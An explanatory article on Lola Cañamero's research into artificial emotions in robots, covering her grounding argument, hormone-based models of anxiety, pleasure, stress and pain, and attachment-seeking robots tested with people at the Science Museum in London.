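# Lola Cañamero on artificial emotions and affect in robots

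## Who is Lola Cañamero, and what does she count as an emotion in a robot?

Lola Cañamero is a roboticist who builds machines with artificial emotions and uses them to study what emotions do. She trained first as a philosopher and has worked on emotion in robots since 1995. She is now professor of robotics and neuroscience at CY Cergy Paris University, which shares the ETIS laboratory with the engineering school ENSEA and the French national research centre, CNRS. ENSEA's *The ETIS laboratory* names her as director of the laboratory, which has about 170 people.

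Cañamero is more interested in emotion as part of how a robot runs itself than in the faces and voices many robots use to display emotion to people. On her account, a robot has something like fear when a mechanism inside it registers a threat to its own needs and changes what it perceives or does as a result, whether or not it looks frightened. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions*, an article on brains and robots, made the same distinction between emotional expression for communication and emotion as a mechanism that organises behaviour.

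### From philosophy to robots

In CY Initiative's 2021 interview, *Emotion and robotics, focus on the research work of Professor Lola Cañamero*, she recalled spending seven years on philosophy in Spain, with a particular interest in how an agent gets to know the world and decides what to do in it. Artificial intelligence attracted her because she could write a hypothesis as a program and test it. Her doctorate in computer science at the University of Paris-Sud was on recognising other agents' plans from their observed behaviour, with car driving as the test case. This was classical AI, which models reasoning as people experience it.

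As a doctoral student, Cañamero spent some months in Luc Steels's laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Rodney Brooks was on sabbatical. Steels and Brooks had founded embodied AI, the approach that treats intelligence as arising from a body interacting with the real world, not from reasoning over symbols alone. She joined Brooks's group at MIT as a postdoc in 1995–96. She says in ETIS's *10 inspiring women of information and computer science* that she was interested there in how very simple robots could interact with the world in very complex ways. The hard part was getting such robots to decide for themselves. She learned from neuroscience that emotions are essential to making decisions, and she began to model them.

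She returned to Steels in Brussels for a second postdoc. She joined the University of Hertfordshire in 2001, ran a laboratory there on emotion, cognition and interaction, and moved to Cergy in September 2020. She told ETIS that people who hear she works in robotics assume she means social robotics, which she calls a prejudice. She studies robots that make decisions autonomously, and has sometimes been the only woman at a conference in that field.

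Lola Cañamero's official biography, included in CY Advanced Studies' *e-Guest Lecture* (2021), credits her with a pioneering role in the community of researchers who model emotion. Official biographies tend to be generous, but she did contribute to a long series of meetings. These included a 1998 workshop in Zurich, "Grounding Emotions in Adaptive Systems", and a symposium held in Orlando the same year by the American AI association AAAI, "Emotional and Intelligent: The Tangled Knot of Cognition". The Austrian research institute OFAI, announcing a later symposium, traced the field's dialogue back to these events. *Grounding Emotions in Adaptive Systems* (Petta and Cañamero, 2001) continued the workshop's theme in a special issue of a journal. AAAI held a second symposium in 2001, and the contributions included her paper on building emotional artifacts for social worlds (AAAI, 2001).

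She wrote the preface to AISB's *Agents that Want and Like* (2005), the proceedings of a British symposium. Her publication list on a French open archive, *Lola Cañamero*, includes the proceedings of the 2022 conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour and a 2023 book chapter that still has the "tangled knot" in its title. She also had leading roles in three European projects: HUMAINE, on emotion-oriented information technology; FEELIX GROWING, on emotional development; and ALIZ-E, on robot companions for children with diabetes.

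### The working vocabulary

Action selection is the problem of deciding what to do next when several needs compete. In *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research*, Cañamero (2019) describes the simplest case as a robot that must find both food and water, which are in different places. The robot's levels of energy and water are its essential variables, internal quantities that must stay within limits for it to keep working. Keeping them within those limits is called homeostasis. A motivation is an urge to act that grows with an internal deficit and with signs of something that could correct it, so a slightly hungry robot may still eat if food is right in front of it.

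Scarinzi and Cañamero (2022), in *Toward Affective Interactions*, describe emotions as "second-order" controls because they alter the priorities among motivations and the way the robot carries out its behaviour. Many of Cañamero's robots use a simulated hormone to make these changes. This hormonal modulation changes how the robot perceives, learns or acts without adding a new behaviour.

Psychologists also describe emotional states along dimensions such as valence, which is how positive or negative a state is, and arousal, which is how activated or agitated it is. Hedonic quality is liking something for itself, apart from any need it satisfies. Some of Cañamero's work with developmental psychologists concerns attachment, the bond through which an infant, or a robot modelled on one, uses a caregiver for comfort and as a base for exploring.

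Cañamero tries to build deep models of emotion, in which an internal affective system produces the outward signs of emotion. Shallow models produce only the signs. A deep model may still lack subjective experience, which is what a state feels like to the one who has it. Philosophers often connect the question of whether a machine has such experience with whether it could be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong.

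### The grounding argument

Grounding, in Cañamero's sense, means tying a robot's emotions to its own body, needs and interactions so that they matter to its functioning. Her case for it starts from the idea that an emotion is something that does a particular job for an agent, and that one recognises it by the job. She takes this from the psychologist Nico Frijda, who saw emotions as ways of changing or maintaining the relation between an agent and its surroundings. Anger blocks influences from the environment, and fear protects the agent against them. Sadness stops or delays an engagement that the agent is not prepared for. Anxiety reduces the risk of dealing with something unknown. Frijda also set out what an emotion system as a whole has to do:

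- signal that an event is relevant to the agent's concerns;
- detect difficulties in dealing with the event;
- provide goals for solving those difficulties, reset priorities and reallocate resources;
- do this for all concerns in parallel.

Cañamero concludes that, from a functional point of view, a system with mechanisms for some of these functions has emotions in part, whatever its body or design. She does not assume that emotions always help. In her early simulations, an agent with too much anger could bump into things and harm itself. She also told CY Initiative that human emotional expression includes useless leftovers of evolution, which may be irrelevant to a robot.

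All of Frijda's functions depend on the agent having concerns. An alarm is useless to an agent with nothing to gain or lose, so emotion must work by evaluating events against the agent's concerns. Cañamero (2000), in *Designing Emotions for Activity Selection*, had already applied this to design. She wrote that emotions preserve an agent's goals by changing or maintaining its relation to its environment, not by changing the environment itself. Running from a predator, for example, changes an animal's distance from it. The designer should therefore begin with what the environment, the task and the robot's architecture demand before choosing the emotions.

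A programmer can write the concerns in. In much robot learning, the programmer defines a reward and the robot adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Cañamero reviewed the field for the journal *Neural Networks* in 2005. Baxter (2007), in a detailed outline of her review titled *Emotion understanding from the perspective of autonomous robots research*, records that she saw a problem in making such reward signals meaningful to the robot. The more biologically plausible approach is to give the robot an internal value system, rooted in survival, from which it learns what counts as reward and punishment. On this view, a robot has concerns of its own only if it has internal needs that can go unmet. If its energy can run out, for example, food is good for it even without a programmed reward.

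This step is easier to doubt than the others. In one of her later experiments, with the small humanoid robot Nao, the essential variables were energy and hydration, and small coloured balls stood for food and water. But a Nao does not need water, and its hydration level was a number that the programmers chose to make important, much as they might have chosen a reward. The hydration level competed with another need and governed what the robot did from moment to moment, whereas a reward usually marks success at one task, but this is a difference of organisation and probably one of degree. A battery that really goes flat would be a better example. Baxter also reports a partial remedy from the 2005 review, which is to use models in which emotions develop or evolve, so that less of what matters to the robot comes directly from its designer.

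Cañamero concludes from needs of this kind that emotion must be integral to the robot's architecture and rooted in its body. Part of the support comes from the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who argued that a robot could have emotions only if it were situated in the world and had an internal constitution similar to a human's in the relevant respects. If it only behaved as if it had emotions, its builders would be "merely fooling humans into judging that the robot has emotions".

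Cañamero uses Frijda to narrow down what "relevant respects" means. Humans are autonomous, have limited energy and processing power, pursue several concerns at once and use signals to interact. They live with scarce resources, uncertainty and other agents. A robot can share all of this without having anything like a human brain.

The neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous gave Cañamero her reason for spreading emotion through the whole system. He regards emotions as patterns of neuromodulation, the chemical influences that change how neural circuits respond, rather than as patterns of neural activity. On this view, the same brain structures support both cognition, which is the state of their information processing, and emotion, which is the state of their modulation. This helps explain why an emotion can long outlast its cause, since modulation can last far longer than neural activity, which runs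 in milliseconds.

Fellous drew practical rules for robots from the theory. Designers should let each emotion follow its own course over time and interact with the others, rather than put emotion in a separate module or treat it as simply the result of a cognitive evaluation. Cañamero's hormone models largely follow these rules. She prefers the word "hormonal" to "neural" because she thinks emotion involves the whole body, not just the brain.

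Her conclusion depends on Fellous or a similar argument, because a robot could satisfy Frijda's list with needs that really go unmet and a separate module that monitors them and issues commands. The claim that emotion pervades the architecture is about how brains work, and this part of the grounding argument is only as strong as the evidence for that claim.

Cañamero follows the AI pioneer Herbert Simon in distinguishing two kinds of model. The first predicts a system's behaviour from premises, as a weather program does. The second shares a few key features with the system and operates in the same environment under the same laws. In Simon's example, an artificial satellite is a moon rather than a simulation of one. Cañamero places computational models of emotion in the first group and embodied autonomous robots in the second. Simon thought the second kind could yield new knowledge about poorly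 understood systems, which is a large part of its appeal for her.

If she is right, a robot with the proper internal organisation is a simple instance of an emotional agent. A satellite counts as a moon because being a moon involves little more than orbiting a planet. But the comparison assumes that having an emotion likewise involves little more than regulating oneself in a certain way. People disagree about that, and anyone who thinks subjective experience is essential will reject it. Her earliest agents also fit Simon's description poorly, because they existed in a simulated two-dimensional world.

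It is unclear how much of a body the argument requires. Some of Cañamero's robots were small Lego machines, but Scarinzi and Cañamero set a much higher standard. They describe emotion as a loop in which something in the surroundings affects the body, the body's response influences how the situation appears, and a readiness to move follows. When two partners interact, each one's movements feed into the other's loop, so an emotion such as joy belongs to the whole encounter and not just to one participant. On their account, a robot that joined in with a person would need, to some degree, the form and sensorimotor capacities of a living body, and sensations like those of a lived body. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke calls this organismoid embodiment.

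No Lego robot comes close to that. The article can't be read simply as a statement of Cañamero's position, because its note on contributions credits Alfonsina Scarinzi with developing the main thesis and writing the text. Cañamero helped interpret the research on emotion and AI.

### Objections

Cañamero's best argument for giving robots emotions is practical. She and Orlando Avila-García ran an experiment in which two Lego robots competed for the same resources. The robots were too easily distracted, and they got stuck when a rival blocked their way. A single simulated hormone acting on perception dealt with both problems without any new behaviour. An engineer might object that two added rules would do the same job, one to keep the robot on task and one to make it push a rival. The engineer might also point out that the hormone affected two different sensors under two different conditions,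 so it looks rather like two rules itself.

Cañamero does not want the link between emotion and intelligence to become an unquestioned assumption, according to Baxter's outline of the 2005 review. The obvious check is to have a robot perform the same task with and without emotions. Such experiments can show that a mechanism helps, but not that it deserves to be called an emotion. They also do not compare the mechanism with the engineer's rules unless someone builds those too.

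Cañamero has a separate reason for keeping the word "emotion". In the abstract of her 2021 lecture for CY Advanced Studies, she wrote that giving robots emotions makes sense in its own right, partly because it makes the robots more adaptive and partly because it lets researchers study emotions and their functions across animals and machines. The word is therefore useful if findings carry over between animals and machines. But when modellers call part of a program an "amygdala", she asks which properties justify the term and how misleading it might be. A critic could fairly ask the same about "fear".

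Cañamero concedes another weakness in Frijda's list, which specifies what emotions do but not the mechanism behind them. Frijda and colleagues first built their model in the style of classical AI, around appraisal, the evaluation of events. Cañamero used the same functions in 1997 for agents designed from the opposite perspective. She welcomes this freedom because researchers can build rival mechanisms and see how they perform. That is reasonable as a research programme, but it creates a problem for the grounding argument. If a symbolic program and an agent with a physiology can both carry out Frijda's functions, the functions give no reason to prefer the physiology, and that reason has to come from Adolphs and Fellous or from experiments.

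Cañamero herself raised the problem of circularity. A theorist decides that emotions are X, Y and Z, calls anything that shows X, Y and Z an emotion, and excludes everything else. To guard against this, she suggested taking criteria from a comparison across disciplines as well as from the theory itself. This makes the criteria less arbitrary, but emotions are still identified by checking against a list.

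Another precaution is to let emotions emerge instead of designing them in. Baxter lists over-attribution, where the designer credits the robot with more than it has, among the drawbacks of designing emotions in advance, and calls emergent approaches a promising way to counter it. Cañamero has made much the same criticism of her own 1997 agents. She had given each emotion its function beforehand, so the model could not explain how emotional traits might arise as side effects of other processes, or what minimal set of mechanisms would produce "emotion-like" behaviour. She adds that such behaviour would still have to qualify as emotion-like "according to some criteria", so someone has to choose the criteria.

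## How do emotions, pleasure and pain work inside her robots?

Cañamero's first emotional agents, from the 1990s, had eight motivations and six basic emotions. They were so complex that it was hard to tell which part of the design caused their behavior. Many of her later robots have only two or three needs and one or two simulated hormones, which makes it easier to see what an emotion-like mechanism contributes.

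### The Gridland agents

Cañamero described these agents in *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997). The plan was to take an artificial creature through stages roughly matching an infant's mental development, and these agents represented the newborn stage. Bodily needs and basic emotions drove most of their behaviour. The project followed Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that intelligence comes from many simple processes working together with none in charge.

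The creature lived in Gridland, a simulated two-dimensional world. Gridland contained resources that the agents had to consume to survive, obstacles that could block their way to these resources, and other objects of various shapes. It also contained friendly agents of the creature's own kind and hostile ones that could attack and kill.

Each agent had a simulated physiology made up of essential variables and hormones. Some hormones excited or inhibited the whole system, while others acted only on particular receptors. Emotions were a second system of control on top of the agent's motivations. An emotion released hormones that changed the agent's priorities, so it could override the motivation that would otherwise have guided the agent's behavior. An agent that badly needed food could still put its safety first when an enemy was near.

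Cañamero chose each emotion's triggers and effects so that it did one of the jobs on Frijda's list. The emotions normally helped an agent keep its essential variables within limits, but they could also do damage. Too much anger made an agent bump into things and could upset the neural network it used to recognise objects. Cañamero describes the result as a "confused" state in which the agent might interact with the wrong object. The hormones reached many parts of the agent at once, which made emotions powerful but excessive ones hard to contain.

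A researcher can vary the strength of anger in a model like this and measure how long the agents survive, to find out when anger helps or harms them. The model is much less useful for explaining why animals have anger, because Cañamero built anger's function into it.

### Competition and threat

The Lego robots that Avila-García and Cañamero built in 2004 ran a simplified version of the Gridland architecture. Each robot had two essential variables, and the arena had two resources, light and dark patterns on the floor. A robot could detect a resource only when on top of it. A robot on its own survived easily.

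When Avila-García and Cañamero put two identical robots in the arena, the robots often died. A robot consuming a resource kept the other off it. The robots also spent too long on whichever resource they happened to find and ran out of the one they needed more. Neither could recognise the other, because its bumpers registered a collision with a rival the same way as a collision with a wall.

Avila-García and Cañamero treated this as a problem of attention. They added a hormone that changed what a robot perceived when it was in great need, and left its behaviours unchanged. If the robot was close to death, the hormone made the less useful resource less noticeable, and the robot often drove past it. If the robot still had some reserves, the hormone made it ignore its bumpers, so it kept going after a collision instead of reversing as usual, and pushed its rival off the resource. A robot close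 to death still reversed, and so gave up the contest.

Cañamero calls this "flee-fight" behaviour and reports that it greatly improved survival. Nobody had programmed a routine for fighting or fleeing, but Avila-García and Cañamero had decided when the robot would ignore its bumpers, so only part of the behaviour emerged by itself. The hormone's advantage over the engineer's explicit rule for pushing a rival is that the robot doesn't need to identify rivals, but it also pushed everything else. A robot stuck in a corner could keep driving into the wall until it died, which Cañamero compares to misdirected aggression in animals.

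In 2007 the same two researchers made one robot a predator and the other its prey. The prey detected the predator by its infrared light, and a touch sensor registered attacks as internal damage. Damage was a third essential variable, and the prey could heal only in a nest in one corner of the arena.

The architecture that had worked for two competitors failed with a predator and prey. The robots moved at the same speed, so the prey could rarely escape for long enough to heal or feed. A faster escape didn't solve the problem, because the predator still kept interrupting and damaging the prey, so the prey had to react before the attack.

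Avila-García and Cañamero therefore gave the prey a second hormone, which raised the level of damage it perceived. The prey released this hormone when it sensed the predator, and the hormone faded slowly. As a result, the prey began to perceive damage while still unharmed, and perceived more if the predator was close or had attacked often or recently. It moved away earlier and survived more easily. Cañamero regards this as a simple model of how anxiety helps an animal anticipate harm.

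The prey did better with an inaccurate reading of its own body than with an accurate one. But in an earlier version of the experiment, the hormone made the prey stop feeding and return to the nest before it had eaten enough.

These robots show that a single change in perception can make a simple machine more adaptable. It is less clear how far the results apply to other machines. O'Bryne, whose doctoral thesis Cañamero supervised, also tested Lego robots as predator and prey and found that a robot's performance depended on its body and environment as well as its control system.

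### One decision, with numbers

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, published the formula that their robot used to compare its needs:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The deficit is how far an essential variable has fallen below its ideal level. The cue is the apparent size of the nearest matching resource, or zero if the robot can't see one. Alpha (α) is the weight the robot gives to what it sees.

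The Nao robot needed energy and hydration. Its deficit in each ran from 0 to 100 and rose steadily, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. If it started with both at 20 and found nothing, it lasted three minutes and twenty seconds. Each "bite" from a ball of food or drink cut the matching deficit by 10. The robot chose what to do next eight times a second, giving priority to hunger or thirst, whichever was stronger. The stronger motivation controlled smaller behaviours, such as wandering, turning the head to search, walking towards a ball and eating.

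Suppose the robot has an energy deficit of 40 and a hydration deficit of 45. It can see food but no drink, and the food has a cue value of 1. These values are invented for illustration, but the α settings come from the experiments.

- With α at 0.1, hunger is 40 + (40 × 0.1 × 1) = 44. Thirst is 45, because the robot sees no drink. The robot ignores the food and goes on looking for drink.
- With α at 0.35, hunger is 40 + (40 × 0.35 × 1) = 54. The robot stops to eat, although it needs drink more.

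The robot loses little by stopping to eat first if the drink is nearby, but the delay could be fatal if the drink is behind an obstacle.

The formula also means that a robot with no deficit has no motivation, however much food it can see. Seeing food can make it start eating too early or continue for too long, but cannot make it eat when it is completely full.

### Pleasure

Roboticists who model pleasure mostly use it as a reward from which a robot learns. Cos, Cañamero, Hayes and Gillies did this in *Hedonic Value: Enhancing Adaptation for Motivated Agents* (2013), where the value of a reward depended on the agent's motivational state. Lewis and Cañamero asked whether pleasure could be useful to a robot that did not learn. In their Nao robot, pleasure was a hormone that set α, so more pleasure increased the robot's attraction to any resource it needed and could see.

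Lewis and Cañamero compared three kinds of pleasure. The first came from satisfying a need. The robot released the hormone when a deficit began to fall, or to fall faster, so the pleasure marked an improvement rather than a comfortable state. The second was a constant level of hormone, whatever the robot did, which they liken to a natural background level, a drug or a pathological condition. The third was an extra dose the robot received for eating or drinking, regardless of nutritional value. This represented hedonic quality, like enjoying a taste.

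The first kind gives the robot a very short memory of how things are going. In the example above, α was 0.1 because the robot had not eaten recently. Suppose the robot has the same deficits, 40 and 45, but has just taken a bite that lowered its energy deficit from 50 to 40. In the experiments, a bite raised the hormone from its background level of 10 to about 26, which put α at 0.26. Hunger is now 40 + (40 × 0.26 × 1) = 50.4, so the robot takes another bite. That lowers the energy deficit to 30 and raises α to 0.42 at most. Hunger is then no more than 42.6, and the robot leaves to look for drink.

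With the same deficits and the same things in view, the robot therefore chooses differently depending on whether it has just eaten. The effect soon wears off, since half of the extra hormone disappears in 3.3 seconds.

Lewis and Cañamero tested this robot in a walled arena two metres square. They measured discomfort from 0 to 100 using a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the worse of the two deficits, and a dead robot always scores 100. With an ordinary average, a robot that had died of thirst with a full battery would score 50, lower than a living robot with both deficits at 60.

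In the first experiment, the arena had plenty of food and drink in plain view. In the second, a box in the middle blocked the view, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other. Each version of the robot had ten runs of up to six minutes in each arena. No robot died in the first arena.

| Pleasure hormone | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
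|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Constant, medium | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Constant, high | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Released by satisfying needs | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

In the easy arena, the robot with the most pleasure did best, even though its pleasure had nothing to do with satisfying its needs. In the divided arena, high pleasure still gave the lowest average discomfort, but four robots died, compared with two at medium pleasure. Lewis and Cañamero explain this as a kind of risk-taking, because the robot spent so long on its smaller need that the larger one could get close to the fatal limit before the robot found the right ball. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference between high and medium pleasure in the number of deaths. The nine deaths at low pleasure, where the robot gave up on each resource too soon, are much more convincing.

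The robot whose pleasure depended on its needs did worse than the medium-setting robot in both arenas. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they hadn't tuned its hormone for performance, and they see its main advantage in how it behaved. A robot is persistent if it keeps consuming a resource after the other need has become greater, and opportunistic if it starts consuming a resource that it needs less. With constant pleasure, raising α generally increased both persistence and opportunism. With pleasure from satisfying needs, the robot was about as persistent as the medium version but only about as opportunistic as the low one. Its hormone was high only right after a bite, when more of the same food was in front of it.

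This separation would be useful wherever distractions are harmful but long meals are not. So far it is only promising, because a well-chosen constant did better in these tests.

In the third experiment, on pleasure from the act of consuming, Lewis and Cañamero made food plentiful (six balls) and drink scarce (two). Without any extra pleasure, four of ten robots died and mean discomfort was 57.6. When drinking gave an extra dose of hormone, one robot died and mean discomfort fell to 50.1. The robot drank for longer at each visit, so it had a larger reserve for the next long search.

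With extra pleasure from the plentiful food, three robots died, one fewer than with no extra pleasure, and discomfort fell to 52.2. Lewis and Cañamero hadn't expected this improvement. The extra pleasure had increased the imbalance between the robot's needs, because thirst was the larger need for more of the time. Their explanation is that a robot that ate for longer was thirstier when it reached the drink, and so drank more as well. Again, there were too few deaths to rank the three versions with any confidence.

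It is also doubtful whether the experiment isolated pleasure unrelated to need. Every ball that gave the robot extra pleasure also gave it food or water, in the same amount per bite. Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that they could have got a similar effect by making the robot release more hormone when its thirst fell. The two mechanisms would behave differently if some foods were more nourishing than others. A separate pleasure in eating could then keep the robot at a poor but necessary source of food. It could also lead the robot to something delicious and almost useless, a danger that Lewis and Cañamero mention but that nothing in the arena could produce. A separate pleasure could also follow its own rules, for example by making a resource more enjoyable if the robot had not consumed it for some time.

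The two kinds of pleasure could also differ in timing, which might explain why an animal would need both. Digestion takes time, so the relief of a need can come long after the meal. Pleasure in the taste comes at once and can keep the animal eating in the meantime. Their Nao had no such delay, because each bite reduced its deficit almost immediately.

Lewis and Cañamero also describe an idealised case in which two robots search for equally long and consume equal amounts, but one stays further from the fatal limit because it persists for longer with the scarce resource. The robots would look identical to an observer, and only their internal readings would show the difference in their wellbeing, meaning how well they are maintaining their essential variables. This is a practical argument for using deep models rather than recording outward behaviour alone.

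### Stress and pain

Cañamero has also used robots to model mental disorder. In *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (2019), she and Lewis studied how stress could start and sustain compulsive behaviour, and how the behaviour might respond to treatment that prevents a patient from acting on the compulsion.

Her work on pain returns to the problem of the prey robot, which had to find what it needed while under threat from a predator. L'Haridon and Cañamero (2023), in *The effects of stress and predation on pain perception in robots*, start from the observation that pain doesn't correspond exactly to damage, as people with chronic pain show. Stress can also change how pain feels. In the robot, a simulated stress hormone, cortisol, altered the perception of pain, which influenced the behaviour the robot selected. "Pain" here means a signal with a particular role in controlling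 the robot, which leaves open whether the robot could suffer.

L'Haridon and Cañamero varied how much predation the robot faced and when. Pain that changed with stress was an advantage where predators and other stressful dangers were common, but was less adaptive where they were rare.

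## How do people respond to her expressive and attachment-seeking robots?

Feelix, a LEGO face that Cañamero built with Jakob Fredslund, had only a few moving parts and changed its expression when touched. They tested whether people could tell which emotion it was showing. Cañamero preferred a caricature to a realistic face. A caricature suits this kind of test because a researcher can easily see which features carry an expression, and people don't expect a LEGO face to do everything a human face does.

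Cañamero thinks shallow modelling can be enough for a brief encounter, but that a long relationship needs a deep model. Someone who lives with a robot has many more chances to notice whether its expressions fit its situation than someone who meets it for a few minutes. Freiberger (2010) reported a similar concern among Cañamero's team in *Baby robots feel the love*, an article for the mathematics magazine *Plus*. The team expected people to find robots alien, repetitive and eventually boring unless the robots could interact, learn and show emotions.

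### A robot that looks for its caregiver

Cañamero coordinated FEELIX GROWING, a European project on emotional development, where she worked with developmental psychologists including Kim Bard and Jacqueline Nadel. They took their main idea from John Bowlby, the founder of attachment theory, who called the caregiver a "secure base" for the infant.

Psychologists usually test attachment by briefly leaving an infant with a stranger and watching how it reacts when the caregiver returns. Cañamero and her colleagues instead studied the stress an infant feels when it meets new things while exploring. An earlier robot had bonded with the first person it saw at "birth", whereas the new robots used a caregiver to cope with the stress of learning.

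Hiolle and Cañamero (2008), in *Why should you care?*, described a robot whose arousal rose when its neural networks had not yet settled on a stable picture of its surroundings. High arousal made the robot look for its caregiver, and comfort brought the arousal down. Freiberger gives a simplified version of their 2008 model:

- with no comfort, arousal = (surprise + mastery) / 2
- with comfort, arousal = previous arousal − (α × comfort)
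- after the caregiver stops, comfort = β × previous comfort

Surprise is the mismatch between what the robot senses and what it can recall. Mastery measures how well the robot classifies new impressions, but the name is misleading because the number falls as the robot improves. Alpha (α) sets how strongly comfort soothes the robot, and is unrelated to the α in the pleasure experiments. Beta (β), a number below 1, sets how long the comfort lasts. In Freiberger's example, seeing the caregiver counts as 0.5, a stroke as 0.8, and both together as 1.

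The version in Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012), *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, is more elaborate. It controlled an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, on a child's play mat covered with toys. "Mastery" became "categorisation adjustment", the total change in the connections of a network that sorts what the robot senses into categories. The robot also kept two running averages of arousal. A peak in the short-term average made it bark. The longer-term average decided what it did next:

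- if arousal was low, it turned to the right to find something new;
- if arousal was in the middle, it stayed still and learned what was in front of it;
- if arousal was high, it moved its head around in search of a human face.

Comfort lowered only the longer-term average, so the Aibo could bark at a new toy even while someone was stroking it. Lights on its head flashed faster as its arousal rose.

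Hiolle and colleagues compare arousal in this model to an infant's level of excitement in the first months of life, and they deliberately left out valence, or whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant. It is "distress" only in the sense that a high level makes the robot look for help.

### Needy and independent robots, step by step

Hiolle and Cañamero gave their robots two profiles, "needy" and "independent". The clearest figures are in Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, which used a Nao standing at a table of coloured toys. The Nao updated its arousal about every 0.3 seconds. If comfort was above 0.1, the robot subtracted 0.6 × comfort from its arousal. Otherwise it used this formula:

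arousal = (5 × previous arousal + stimulation) / 6

Stimulation was the average of the robot's two measures of novelty. The robot looked for a person when arousal reached 0.6 and moved along the table when arousal fell below 0.4. At each step, the needy robot kept 70% of its remaining comfort and the independent robot kept 95%.

Suppose a caregiver has just let go of each robot. Both have an arousal of 0.7, a comfort of 0.3, and a stimulation of 0.8 from something new. These starting values are invented, and the example ignores the brief trace that a touch leaves in the robot's sensors.

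| Step | Needy: comfort | Needy: arousal | Independent: comfort | Independent: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.574 | 0.285 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.486 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.424 | 0.257 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.487 | 0.244 | 0.066 |

The independent robot moves on at step 2, but the needy robot's arousal never falls below 0.4. The needy robot's comfort runs out at step 4, its arousal climbs again, and at step 7, about two seconds after the caregiver let go, it looks for a person once more. The independent robot's comfort stays above 0.1 for more than six seconds, and nothing it sees during that time can raise its arousal.

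"Independent" is therefore a slightly odd name. The two profiles differ only in how they process comfort, so two robots that never received any would behave the same. The independent robot copes alone for longer because the comfort it has already received lasts longer. It is also slower to comfort. One step of stroking raises its comfort from 0 to only 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the needy robot.

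### Three days at the Science Museum

In 2009 Hiolle, Cañamero and two psychologists, Marina Davila-Ross and Kim Bard, took the Aibo to the Science Museum in London for three days. They recruited 21 adults aged 19 to 60, most of them women. Each person sat on the play mat and spent three minutes with each profile, filling in a questionnaire after each session. The participants did not know how the profiles differed, and half of them met the needy one first.

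| Rating (1 to 5) | Needy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Ease of interaction | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 |
| Predictability | 2.93 | 2.47 |

All the differences except the one in predictability were statistically significant. Freiberger quotes the researchers as saying that most people found the other robot "boring, less entertaining and even frustrating". The preference is large for such a small study, and the order in which people met the robots made no significant difference.

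It is much less certain that people liked the needy robot because it needed them. It also reacted faster and more often, and people noticed. Reactivity and ease of interaction had two of the largest gaps in the table, while willingness to assist had the smallest significant gap. People may simply prefer a robot that does something when they touch it. Hiolle and colleagues suggested a useful follow-up with a robot that explores at random instead of following its arousal. A robot that reacted quickly but never looked for help would test more directly whether neediness matters.

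People's behavior supports the preference less clearly than what they said. An abstract for the first paper on the study, *Assessing human reactions to different robot attachment profiles* (2009), concluded that people gave active, caretaking-like responses that matched the robot's profile. But in the fuller analysis of 2012, the robot's touch sensors recorded no significant difference in physical contact. An independent coder who didn't know the hypotheses also watched about 100 seconds of each video and found somewhat more affectionate gestures with the needy robot, but the difference fell just short of significance.

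The coder found significantly fewer negative gestures towards the needy robot than towards the independent one. Negative gestures included rough handling, but also holding the robot still or repeatedly moving it back when it turned away. The independent robot spent more time turning in search of something new, so people had more reason to hold it or put it back. The difference could reflect how the robots moved as much as how people felt about them.

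The briefing probably mattered too. The researchers told people that this was a "baby" Aibo learning with its caregiver's help, compared it to a child, and explained that stroking would calm it. A 2010 study by Hiolle, Cañamero and others suggests that such a story can have an effect. In an imitation game with a Nao robot, adults timed their responses as they might with a child when they were convinced that the robot had childlike abilities, and this timing helped it learn.

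The museum study shows that adults will readily play caregiver for three minutes to a robot dog introduced as a baby. By Cañamero's own reasoning, shallow modelling might have worked just as well in such a short interaction. Nobody compared the Aibo with a robot that followed a script to bark and search for faces, so the study can't show that people responded to the Aibo's arousal system.

### "For the first time"

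In August 2010 the team unveiled new prototypes. Freiberger reported that researchers had "for the first time created robots that can develop and express emotions". According to the article, the robots could express anger, fear, sadness, happiness, excitement and pride, and would look for hugs when they felt sad.

The article's claim of a "first" is wrong as it stands. Cañamero's simulated Gridland agents had six basic emotions in 1997, and Feelix was a physical robot that showed emotions on its face. The article also makes a narrower claim, that nobody had previously used models of early attachment in humans and other primates to program robots. This is closer to the truth, since Hiolle and colleagues wrote that attachment was largely unexplored in robotics, apart from a thought experiment and one rather distant use of the theory.

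The newer robots could express emotions, including sadness and pride, by hunching their shoulders, raising their arms or cowering. The arousal model that Freiberger went on to explain has two measures of how well the robot is learning and one of comfort, which raise or lower its arousal level. It does not include sadness or pride. The newer robots also went further than the Aibo in forming bonds. According to Freiberger, they could become particularly attached to a person whose way of interacting suited them, and the bond grew stronger with more interaction.

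The article's equations describe something like a thermostat that responds to novelty and that a person can turn down. On Cañamero's functional account, that is enough to count as part of an emotion. But most people who read that a robot "feels sad" will imagine much more, and a reader could easily conclude that the robots had a full set of human emotions.

### Is there a best way to care for a robot?

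The caregiver's behaviour also affected what the robot learned. Before the museum study, Hiolle and colleagues had an experimenter look after the Aibo in two extreme ways. The experimenter answered every call for attention in ten runs, and in another ten stroked the robot a few times at the start and then left it alone. Each run lasted ten minutes. Average surprise was 0.35 when the robot received care and 0.65 when it was left alone, so it had learned to recognise the play mat much better with care. The difference in categorisation adjustment was smaller, 0.60 against 0.64.

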